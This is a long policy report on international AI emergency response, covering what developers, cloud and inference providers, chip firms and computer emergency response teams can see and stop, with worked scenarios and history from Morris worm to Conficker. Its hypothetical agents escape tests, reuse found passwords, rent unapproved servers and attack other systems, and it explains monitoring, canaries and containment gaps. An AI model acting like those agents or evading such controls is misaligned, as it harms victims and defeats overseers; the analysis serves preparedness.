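# The role of AI developers, cloud providers and chip firms in international AI emergency response

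## What is an AI emergency response, and who could take part in it?

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm faster than ordinary regulation or diplomacy can act. Emergency response means working out what is happening once such an event has begun, warning those who need to know, stopping the event and repairing the damage. Computer security teams have done this kind of work for decades, and governments have standing arrangements for alerting each other to epidemics and nuclear accidents. AI emergency response borrows from both, but the system involved usually belongs to a private company, often runs on computers rented from a second company, and can do harm in countries where neither company has staff.

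No international body is responsible for running the response to an AI emergency. Companies hold much of the evidence and most of the means of stopping one, so anyone planning for an emergency that crosses borders has to decide what role companies should have.

### Which events are in scope

A person may misuse an AI system that works as designed, for instance to attack a bank. A system may also malfunction without anyone intending harm, or act outside its instructions. On 16 October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an official definition of this last case in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They call it an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump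 administration's term for AI. In such an incident, one or more AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own, take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set.

The definition depends on the word "uninstructed". If a hostile web page hijacks an agent with planted text (a "prompt injection") and the agent then empties a bank account, the agencies count that action as instructed because an attacker directed it, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This distinction makes sense for investigators reviewing the case later, but it is little help during the incident, when responders can see an agent moving money but cannot yet tell who, if anyone, told it to. An emergency response therefore has to cover misuse, accidents and uninstructed action. The workshop report that NIST announced in *Workshop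 on SI Incident Management* (2026) similarly covers attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

Slow harms fall outside AI emergency response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users have risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The paper calls this a standing condition, with no onset and no point of resolution. This condition may do more damage than many emergencies, but there is no single event to contain, and ordinary regulators have time to act.

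Not every sudden incident needs an international response. Gomez and colleagues built a filter of eight criteria to decide which ones do. It first checks whether AI was a cause and whether an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, applies. An incident then goes straight to international escalation if a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen a model's weights (its trained parameters), or if the developer has lost control of the system. This applies even if no one has been hurt. Otherwise, the filter checks whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether containment needs other countries, whether irreversible damage in one country spills into others, and whether a near miss has exposed a flaw that other systems share.

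The argument for acting before harm is confirmed is that a developer may know its weights were stolen but never learn what the thief does with them. Existing legal definitions of an incident mostly require harm. On Gomez and colleagues' reading, SB 53, California's frontier AI law, counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights.

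The filter's designers tested it on ten incidents. Under the filter, five needed international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, needed no international response. Ten cases that the designers chose and scored themselves cannot show how often the filter would be right, but they are a fair way to find its blind spots. Companies have no agreed test either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, found no clear threshold at which a failure of human oversight over an autonomous AI should trigger an emergency response.

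### The stages of a response

Suppose a company in one country is testing an AI agent on computers rented from a cloud provider in a second country. Over a weekend, the agent escapes its test environment, finds a working password and logs into the network of a hospital group in a third country. It begins running its own programs on the hospital's servers, and the booking system starts to fail. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) collects the views of experts at a London meeting in December 2025, who described incidents that spread across jurisdictions in this way.

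Someone first has to detect the problem. The hospital's staff see a failing booking system and probably assume an ordinary fault. The developer is better placed to recognise the problem if it has been monitoring the agent. The US agencies advise developers to monitor an agent's reasoning, outputs and network traffic, and to plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent is outside its boundaries.

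Responders next diagnose what the agent is doing, why, and where else it is. They preserve the evidence, including logs, the exact version of the model, and actions the agent attempted but the system refused. Investigators may still fail to reproduce what happened because the same model can behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of NIST's May 2026 workshop. Because the company with the logs also has a reputation to protect, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the work. The lab would report what it observed separately from what it infers, an independent evaluator would test that account, and public officials would decide how to respond.

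In the example, the developer then has to notify the hospital group, followed by the cloud provider and the authorities. The US agencies ask companies to tell every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and to meet their own legal reporting duties. After that, the agencies ask them to brief NIST and the NSA voluntarily. A company could do all of this without reaching the hospital's own national authorities.

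To contain the incident, responders shut the agent down, pause similar agents and cancel the passwords and access keys it used. Isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can have access to several tools and services. The developer can end its own test and the cloud provider can cut off the rented machines, but the agent's programs may still keep running on the hospital's servers.

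Recovery means rebuilding from trusted copies, fixing the vulnerabilities, and replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. A difficulty unique to AI is that a careless repair after an incident during training can reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to spot next time. The US agencies ask developers to design their recovery procedures to avoid this.

In practice these stages overlap. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A team that waits for a full diagnosis before containing a failure may act too late. Official schemes divide the work differently. NIST's long-standing guide for computer security incidents has four phases, starting with preparation. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025)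 describes Chinese authorities extending the country's emergency framework to advanced AI. That framework runs from prevention through warning and response to recovery.

### Who could take part

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, know those models best and can stop the copies they run. Cloud providers rent out the computers on which developers train and run models. Some already have emergency staff. For example, a speakers' list from NIST (2026) includes the head of the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. Inference providers host and run their own or other people's models for customers, so a model involved in an emergency may be running at a firm that did not make it. Chip firms design and sell the processors these companies use, but usually do not operate them afterwards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face let people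 download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. These sites can remove a model's files but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, and no company can switch those copies off.

On the public side, national computer emergency response teams (CERTs, or CSIRTs) handle security incidents for a whole country. In the United States, CISA does much of this work, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA was missing from the new task force, which experts said could hamper its work with the operators of critical infrastructure. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have technical knowledge and, in several cases, early access to models, but governments set them up to advise. Regulators can compel companies to act, though The Future Society's experts doubted that they have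 the technical capacity to use those powers well.

Foreign ministries carry messages between governments and can keep one country's technical failure from looking like an attack on another. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that before the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026, US officials announced plans for an incident line with China on AI risk. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

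### Sharing, reporting and responding

Plans for AI emergencies often treat any exchange of information as a form of response. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) tries to clear up this confusion. It separates the three activities in its title by when they happen, which way the information flows, what they are for and who does them. The Frontier Model Forum, which published the brief, is an industry-funded non-profit through which several frontier developers share safety and security information.

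| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

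A body that does one of these jobs well, whether sharing, reporting or response, may be unable to do another. A company that tells its competitors about a weakness in its model needs to trust that the admission will not lead to a fine. If a sharing group is also a reporting channel, its members will sensibly say less. The Frontier Model Forum runs a sharing agreement among its members and stays out of mandatory reporting altogether, according to its slides for the NIST workshop two days after the brief. A regulator can demand reports, but the staff who read them may not have the skills, contacts or authority to stop anything. Response requires people on duty with tested procedures and existing relationships. In the hospital example, a sharing group might have circulated a note on the agent's escape technique a month earlier and a regulator might receive a proper report on Wednesday, but neither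 would have removed the agent from the hospital's servers.

The Forum's members have a stake in how governments draw these distinctions. The brief favours precise reporting duties and warns against deadlines too short for proper analysis, and both positions suit companies. But the distinction does not depend on those recommendations. The London meeting, whose 36 experts included officials and civil society groups as well as companies, produced much the same complaint that AI rules often focus on reporting and neglect the capacity to respond.

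A more serious limit is that the Forum has in mind one company handling its own incident, with help from outside specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies. This fits most incidents but leaves open how several companies and governments would work together when, as in the example, none of them can complete the response alone.

### Less attention than prevention

Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, contrasts the extensive work on alignment and prevention with how little there is on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. The London experts thought that many organisations had untested response plans, whereas exercises are compulsory in aviation and nuclear power. China is a partial exception to the focus on prevention, because its prevention and warning mechanisms are still under development.

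Governments and companies have begun to prepare for AI emergencies. The US AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine, and the October key practices followed from the same concern. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, drawing on reporting by Axios, describes OpenAI running exercises and AI executives discussing scenarios such as a swarm of agents escaping an internal test. But much of that planning concerns how the public and politicians would react, which a company can rehearse without speaking to a foreign response team.

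### The question

Do companies need to be standing members of an international response, with roles agreed beforehand, or is it enough that states can call on them when needed?

A company that is a standing member would belong to an operational network, a group of people who can reach each other at any hour and take technical action, rather than a policy forum. It would have a named person on call and would have practised the actions others expect of it. If states merely call on companies, each company deals with its own government, which reaches it through law, contract or a phone call and passes the results abroad. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) offers one domestic model, which draws on US rules for civil aviation, sensitive life-science research and nuclear power and has AI providers settle in advance which events count as incidents.

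The response to WannaCry, the malware that locked computers around the world in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals, offers some support for calling on people as the need arises. Chatham House (2026) found that coordination ran mainly between the private sector and central cyber authorities, through informal exchanges that were quick and effective. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name, though no plan had given him a role. But Chatham House also judged the fix relatively uncomplicated, and Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. There may be no patch for an AI agent loose in someone else's network, or for a stolen model. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues for standing arrangements. It traces the central problem to the lack of a trusted link, set up in advance, between the lab, the evaluators, the officials who can act and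 the institutions that review them.

A company could be a member of an emergency response, with an agreed role and an emergency number, without having any say over whether to shut down a service that millions of people use. Who should lead the response is a separate dispute. The case for membership depends first on what each kind of company can see and stop, and on whether a request that has to go through its home government would arrive in time.

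## What can developers, cloud providers and chip firms each see and stop?

An AI agent typically runs in a loop across several companies' machines. A program on one computer sends the model a record of the task so far. The model, which often runs in another company's data centre, returns the next command. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back, until the task ends or someone stops the loop. Each company involved holds different evidence and can stop the loop at a different point.

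| Firm | What it can see | What it can do within hours | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer running its own model | Requests, commands, accounts and access keys | Cancel keys, suspend accounts, restore an earlier version, withdraw the model | Stop programs on other people's machines or copies of the model it does not run |
| Cloud provider | Customer records, rented machines, network traffic | Suspend accounts, stop machines, cut network access, copy disks as evidence | Easily tell what a customer's program is for, or reach another provider's machines |
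| Inference provider | Requests to the models it hosts, and the accounts behind them | Cancel keys, stop serving a model | Repair the model, or stop others from serving it |
| Model host | Uploads and download counts | Remove files, post warnings | Recall downloaded copies |
| Chip firm | Its own sales, and chips whose owners run its monitoring software | Answer questions about buyers and locations | Switch off a chip it has sold |

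### Developers

Because every request includes the record, a developer that runs its own model receives nearly everything the agent has read and every command it has issued, along with the key that identifies the customer. One of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues put through their escalation filter shows the value of this access. A state-sponsored group linked to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

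A developer can cancel an API key within minutes of deciding to do so. The agent using it then gets no further commands, but programs it has already started on other machines keep running. If the fault lies in the model itself, the developer can restore an earlier version or withdraw the model. Either step also disrupts customers unconnected to the incident, so a developer will usually want to find the agent's key first.

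Agents often hold passwords and keys from several companies, and normally only the company that issued a credential can cancel it. In another of the ten cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. The database held about 1.5 million authentication tokens. The researchers could show the danger, but whoever had issued the tokens had to cancel them.

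Developers also cannot see everything. When a cloud company sells the model through its own platform, the logs may stay with the cloud company. Under some business contracts, the developer keeps no record of the customer's requests. The damage usually happens on someone else's systems. Gomez and colleagues call the result "detection asymmetry", in which developers have almost all the early evidence and the least incentive to report it, while the people who could judge the harm never see what set it off. One of their cases is an allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and that OpenAI did not alert the authorities.

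### Patterns that no single developer can see

Some dangers become visible only when several developers compare records. Small incidents with the same root cause can add up to a serious one. EU financial rules already require banks to assess related computer incidents together, but a bank can do that from its own records. Someone misusing AI may use several developers' models, so that each developer sees only a few unremarkable requests.

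Gomez and colleagues conclude that triggers based on patterns need data from across developers, which companies could supply through suitably anonymised sharing arrangements. They also warn that matching incidents between companies is hard. Companies even use different categories. For example, OpenAI's count of ChatGPT users at risk overlaps with Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential" in conversations, but the two can't simply be added together.

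Even if all developers pooled their logs, they would still miss some campaigns. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a cluster of influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence. According to the study, developers' records would not have revealed it.

This is a reason for having a standing channel between developers for emergency response. A government that approaches companies one at a time has to suspect a pattern before it knows what to ask. The United States could partly avoid this problem because many frontier developers are American and it could question all of them at once, but it could not do the same with developers in China.

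Sometimes nobody knows which company to call. In one of the study's cases, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change to his project's code. Investigators had not identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. A victim in that position could have sent the times and account names to every developer and inference provider, and each could have searched its own logs. For this to work, victims need a list of contacts, and the companies must have agreed to search.

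### Cloud providers

A cloud provider knows who is paying, which machines they have rented, when those machines are busy and which addresses they connect to, but it does not normally look inside them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, cites Heim and colleagues' argument that cloud providers can serve as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. In an emergency, the provider's records and its power to cut a customer off matter most.

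Most proposals for using cloud providers as points of control focus on large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that providers already have data on the main indicators regulators would need. It also describes a scheme by Egan and Heim in which a provider counts the chip-hours a customer uses and issues warnings as the total nears a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. The scheme could reveal a company quietly training a very large model. But an agent that has escaped its instructions may need only a few ordinary servers, too few to come near the threshold.

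Monitoring for smaller incidents is harder. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) finds obstacles to each method it considers. Critics have called identity checks on customers incompatible with privacy rules. Checking content may require better privacy technology when customers run their own models or handle highly confidential work. Unusual computing patterns could reveal some misuse, such as using AI to search for software flaws at scale, but it is uncertain whether that would stand out from ordinary customers' use.

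A cloud provider will often learn of an incident from someone else, usually a victim complaining about traffic from one of its addresses. Once it knows, it can act faster than almost anyone. It can cut a machine's network connection but leave the machine running, which preserves evidence in memory that a shutdown would destroy. The main obstacle is collateral damage. The same account may also run a hospital's booking system, so the provider will want good evidence, the customer's consent or a legal order before suspending the whole account.

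A new US rule will give some providers better records of who their customers are. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, issued the rule in November to restrict remote access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). It had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside those controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

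Under the new rule, a company needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes.

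Those records could shorten the search for a customer behind a shell company, but they won't show what an agent is doing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes going much further by legally requiring cloud providers to log all use, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers, but no such international regime exists.

### Inference providers and model hosts

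When an inference provider runs an open-weight model, it receives the requests and holds the customer accounts, and the company that trained the model sees neither. The provider can cancel an API key or stop serving the model within hours, but it may have nobody who knows the model well enough to explain why it misbehaved. Competitors may offer the same model, so withdrawing a dangerous model from paid services only works if the main providers do it at about the same time.

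The operator of a hosting site can see who uploaded a model and roughly how often people have downloaded it. If the problem is a flaw that users can fix, a warning on the model's page may help more than removing the files, because people who already have the model may look there for an update.

### What chip firms can do now

A chip firm knows less about its products with each resale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, sells some directly, while others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Under US export law, Nvidia is not responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knows that the reseller means to divert the chips. Tracing a chip owned by a foreign company may require records that investigators cannot get without the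 help of that company's government.

Nvidia also has Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia wants to use it to verify where exported chips are.

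Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) found no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for companies that fail to comply.

Fleet Intelligence cannot stop anything. Nvidia describes the program on the customer's machine as read-only, meaning it collects data about the hardware but cannot change the machine's settings. Nvidia has also said that neither it nor anyone else can remotely disable its chips, according to Wccftech.

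Some companies both design chips and run them. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked its in-house AI chips across its data centres. Google could stop a program on those machines because it operates the data centres, not because it designed the chips.

### How location verification works

Each advanced AI chip contains a secret key that it can use to prove its identity. In the method Avellar and Grunewald describe, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within roughly 200 kilometres of the landmark. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the chip's location.

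Ordinary network delays make the location estimate rough. Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. Investigators also can't use the method while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship, and a determined owner may be able to falsify the timing.

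The method is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They present the method as a way to detect violations, which inspections and investigations would then follow up. One of their physical checks would require owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. That is fast for export enforcement, but a rogue AI agent in a hospital network could do most of its damage before the chips arrived.

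The US Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

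In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia's November announcement suggests that at least some form of tracking is feasible.

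Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the company is resisting because overseas customers might stop trusting its chips and buy elsewhere.

### Proposals for switching chips off remotely

Even if it becomes law, the Chip Security Act would only show where chips are but would not let anyone disable them. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to check for a valid licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

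*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a similar system, in which a special processor on the chip needs a digital certificate that an outside party regularly renews. If that party stops issuing certificates, the chip stops working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes periodic authorisation, mainly to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful, but does not claim that the system would be perfectly secure.

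How quickly the issuer could stop a chip in an emergency depends largely on how often the certificate needs renewing. With weekly renewal, a chip could keep running for up to a week after the issuer decided to stop it. Hourly renewal would cut that delay to an hour at most, but every data centre would then depend on the issuer's servers staying online. A fault at the issuer could shut down thousands of machines at once and cause another emergency.

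Nvidia's main objection to a built-in off switch, set out in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, is that it would be a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. The company cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government scheme for encryption with built-in official access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also notes that its chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, but the off-switch proposals are aimed at the most advanced AI chips, which most scanners do not use.

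The security objection does not depend on Nvidia's commercial interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that government controls built into chips would create at least a mandatory security weakness, and at worst a back door for monitoring all AI computing. But neither argument counts against simple location checks, which need no off switch, as Transformer points out.

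*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that security hardware fitted alongside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. Someone would also have to find the chips already in use.

For now, chip firms do not need to be on call to contain an AI emergency. They can help in the following days and weeks by tracing who bought a machine or refusing further sales to a company that will not cooperate. The exception is an incident that exploits a flaw in a chip or its software, when responders would need the manufacturer's engineers quickly. An emergency contact at each major chip firm would be enough for such cases.

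### A worked example

The companies in this example are imaginary and the hours are guesses. A delivery company in country A lets an AI agent manage its accounts with three cloud providers, one each in countries A, B and C. The agent uses a model run by a developer in country A. One Friday evening the agent starts renting extra servers nobody approved and uses them to try to log into other organisations' systems.

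| Hour | Who notices | Who can act | What holds them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody. Each provider sees a known customer renting a few more servers | No one yet | Nothing looks unusual enough to check |
| 3 | A university in country C sees the login attempts and complains to Provider C | Provider C can isolate its servers | Someone has to be on duty to read the complaint |
| 5 | Provider C isolates the servers and finds calls to the developer's model in their logs | The developer can cancel the agent's key | Provider C needs the right contact and a legal basis for sharing customer data |
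| 9 | The developer finds the agent's record, which also mentions servers in countries A and B | The developer cancels the key, so the agent gets no more commands | Programs the agent has already started keep running in A and B |
| 10 | Providers A and B hear from the developer | Provider A isolates its servers | Provider B's account also runs the customer's live delivery system, so it wants consent or a court order |
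| 20 | A manager at the delivery company, finally reached at home, confirms that nobody approved the servers | Provider B isolates them | Nothing further, once it has consent |
| Day 4 onwards | Police in country C ask for Provider B's records | A court in country B can order their release | The request has to pass between governments, which can take months |

The last server is isolated seventeen hours after the first complaint, although the technical steps take minutes. Most of the time is spent finding the right person at the developer and resolving Provider B's doubts about whether it may act. A standing network could help with both by keeping an up-to-date contact list and agreeing beforehand what evidence justifies a temporary stop. It could not replace the court order in the final row.

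If the companies passed messages through their governments, Provider C would contact its national response team, which would contact its counterpart in country A, which would contact the developer. That might add an hour if the teams knew each other and had staff on duty, or a weekend if they didn't. The maker of the servers' chips would have no role either way, because the cloud providers already know where their machines are and can stop them.

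### Open-weight models, private machines and firms outside the network

If the same agent used an open-weight model running on the rented servers, there would be no key to cancel, and no developer would have a record of what the agent did. Provider C could isolate its own servers at hour five, but Providers A and B would learn of the agent on their servers only if the customer told them or investigators found a mention of those servers on Provider C's disks. Each provider would have to stop the agent separately, and the best evidence would be on the machines they were shutting down.

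*Beyond Training* cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models have made control through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete, and Gomes's argument that restricting access to open-weight models without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Both have a point, but the largest open-weight models still need expensive machines that many users rent, so cloud and inference providers can stop a good share of the copies. *Beyond Training* treats these companies as necessary but not sufficient for governing AI models in use.

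When the model runs on privately owned hardware, there may be no cloud provider to call. The owner can switch the machine off, and an internet provider may be able to disconnect it. If the owner refuses, the police may need a warrant. A chip firm's sales records are most useful in this situation because they may help identify the owner of an unknown machine, although that could take days and the chips may have been resold. Nvidia's new tracking requirement applies to some cloud companies and would not cover a machine in someone's own server room.

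Some cloud and inference providers will never join a response network. Nvidia and other suppliers have some influence over them, and the new US export rule adds to it. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not explain how it checks its customers, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead with a sale. The threat of losing future chips may eventually persuade a data centre to cooperate, but it won't get an urgent call answered outside working hours. To reach someone quickly, responders would probably have to rely on the national computer emergency response team in the country where the machines are.

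## How do computer emergency response teams and the FIRST network work across borders?

A national computer emergency response team can often find the right person abroad quickly because it already knows its counterpart there. These teams have built their contacts over more than thirty years, mostly without treaties, and companies have belonged to the same networks as governments for much of that time.

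### From the Morris worm to FIRST

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. A design mistake made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. The usual rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network. Researchers at several universities worked out how to stop it but struggled to share the fix because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried their email.

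Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid for a permanent coordination office at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center. Other agencies, companies and universities set up teams, which then needed ways to reach each other. In 1990 they founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. FIRST later said the key issue for its members was exchanging information on new vulnerabilities and wide-ranging attacks.

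Each team serves a defined group, called its "constituency". For a company team, this is the company's own network. A product security team, or PSIRT, deals with flaws in what the company sells. A frontier developer would need a company team if someone broke into its network and a product team if someone found a dangerous weakness in its model.

FIRST grew from 387 member teams in 83 countries (FIRST slides, 2017) to more than 837 teams in 115 countries in the most recent count (SecurityBrief UK). Its members include government agencies such as CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and companies such as Google and Samsung (SecurityBrief US, *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence*, 2026). Companies and governments join under the same rules.

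FIRST describes its members as working together "voluntarily". It cannot order anyone to act, so it cannot make a company disconnect a machine or a government hand over evidence. It can suspend members, as it did with Huawei in 2019 and with Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022, but suspension makes them harder to reach in an emergency.

### How a team joins

Joining FIRST takes about seven months under its rules for new teams (FIRST, 2023). A candidate team first needs two existing members to sponsor it, and its main sponsor should come from outside its parent organisation. The team then grades itself on SIM3, a maturity model for incident teams. FIRST sets minimum grades for eleven of the model's criteria, including whether the team has a mandate from senior management and defined authority to act.

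The main sponsor visits the candidate team, in person or by video, and judges whether other teams can trust it with confidential information. Both sponsors write letters of support, existing members can object, and the board votes. An old leaflet from when FIRST had 307 teams lists an $800 application fee, a $2,000 annual fee and possible financial help for teams that qualify.

FIRST requires every candidate team to give an emergency telephone number, but stating a maximum response time is optional. Under SIM3, a team should promise that a person will react to another team's report within two working days, but FIRST does not require candidates to meet even that standard. Many teams answer much faster, but one that only met the SIM3 minimum could receive a warning about a runaway AI agent on Friday evening and reply on Tuesday.

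FIRST therefore gives its members a directory of vetted people but does not guarantee emergency help. A company that applied after an emergency began would be far too late. FIRST (2024) introduced rules that let organisations without a response team become associates in about two months with one sponsor. An AI safety institute could probably join this way, although SecurityBrief UK counted only four associates. TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams, has a quicker procedure, in which a new team normally needs the support of two accredited teams during a three-week vote.

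### Marking what others may pass on

The sender marks each warning with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, so that even teams that have never met know what they may do with it. A British government centre devised the protocol in 1999, according to SecurityWeek, and FIRST (2022) maintains the current version.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
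| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

In the hospital example, the developer could send national teams the escaped agent's network addresses under TLP:AMBER. The teams could warn the hospitals they serve but could not post the addresses publicly, where whoever was running the agent might see them. A stricter version of TLP:AMBER limits sharing to the recipient's own organisation.

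The Traffic Light Protocol has no legal force. FIRST strongly recommends it to members but does not require it. CISA adopted the current version in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. Someone who ignores a label mainly risks being left out of future warnings. A label also cannot override a court order or a legal duty to report, so a company that sends evidence to a foreign government team has to consider what that country's law might require the team to do with it.

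### Disclosing a flaw in several companies' products

Response teams also deal with flaws that attackers have not yet used. Suppose a researcher finds that a free program for reading image files lets an attacker take over a computer, and dozens of companies have built the program into phones, browsers and medical devices. If she publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before anyone has a fix, but if she tells only one company, the others stay exposed.

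Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program first reports it privately to the program's maintainers. If the finder cannot identify the right people, or too many companies are involved, the finder can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center to take over. The maintainers reproduce the flaw. The coordinator looks for other companies that use the program and contacts their product teams, which may know of customers further down the supply chain.

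Everyone who knows about the flaw then agrees to an embargo, keeping it secret while the companies prepare fixes. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives companies 90 days. On the agreed day, all the companies publish their fixes under a shared reference number, so a hospital's technicians can tell that separate warnings concern the same flaw.

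Adding a company to the embargo means more users will have a fix on publication day, but makes a leak more likely. Even without a leak, one company may release its fix early, and attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Someone else may also discover the flaw independently. A fixed deadline stops a slow company from delaying everyone indefinitely, but may expose that company's customers if its fix isn't ready.

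The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let one program read another's data, ended six days early. Google's researchers reported the flaws to chip makers in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, whose developers work in public, and press reports forced the companies to publish on 3 January. Some smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws only when the public did.

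Intel later told members of Congress that it had not warned US-CERT, the US government's main response team, before the news broke. It said it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws. Companies had spent seven months preparing a worldwide fix without US-CERT. Governments therefore cannot assume that companies will tell them about a serious danger unless there is a prior agreement or a legal duty to do so.

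Some large vendors once had their own consortium for this kind of work, ICASI. It has since merged into FIRST's group for product security incident response teams, according to Help Net Security's *ICASI integrates into FIRST PSIRT SIG to enhance the incident response industry*.

### Conficker: a response run by companies

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) describes in detail how companies and volunteers ran an international response to the Conficker worm largely by themselves. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the study, which draws on interviews with fifteen members of the working group.

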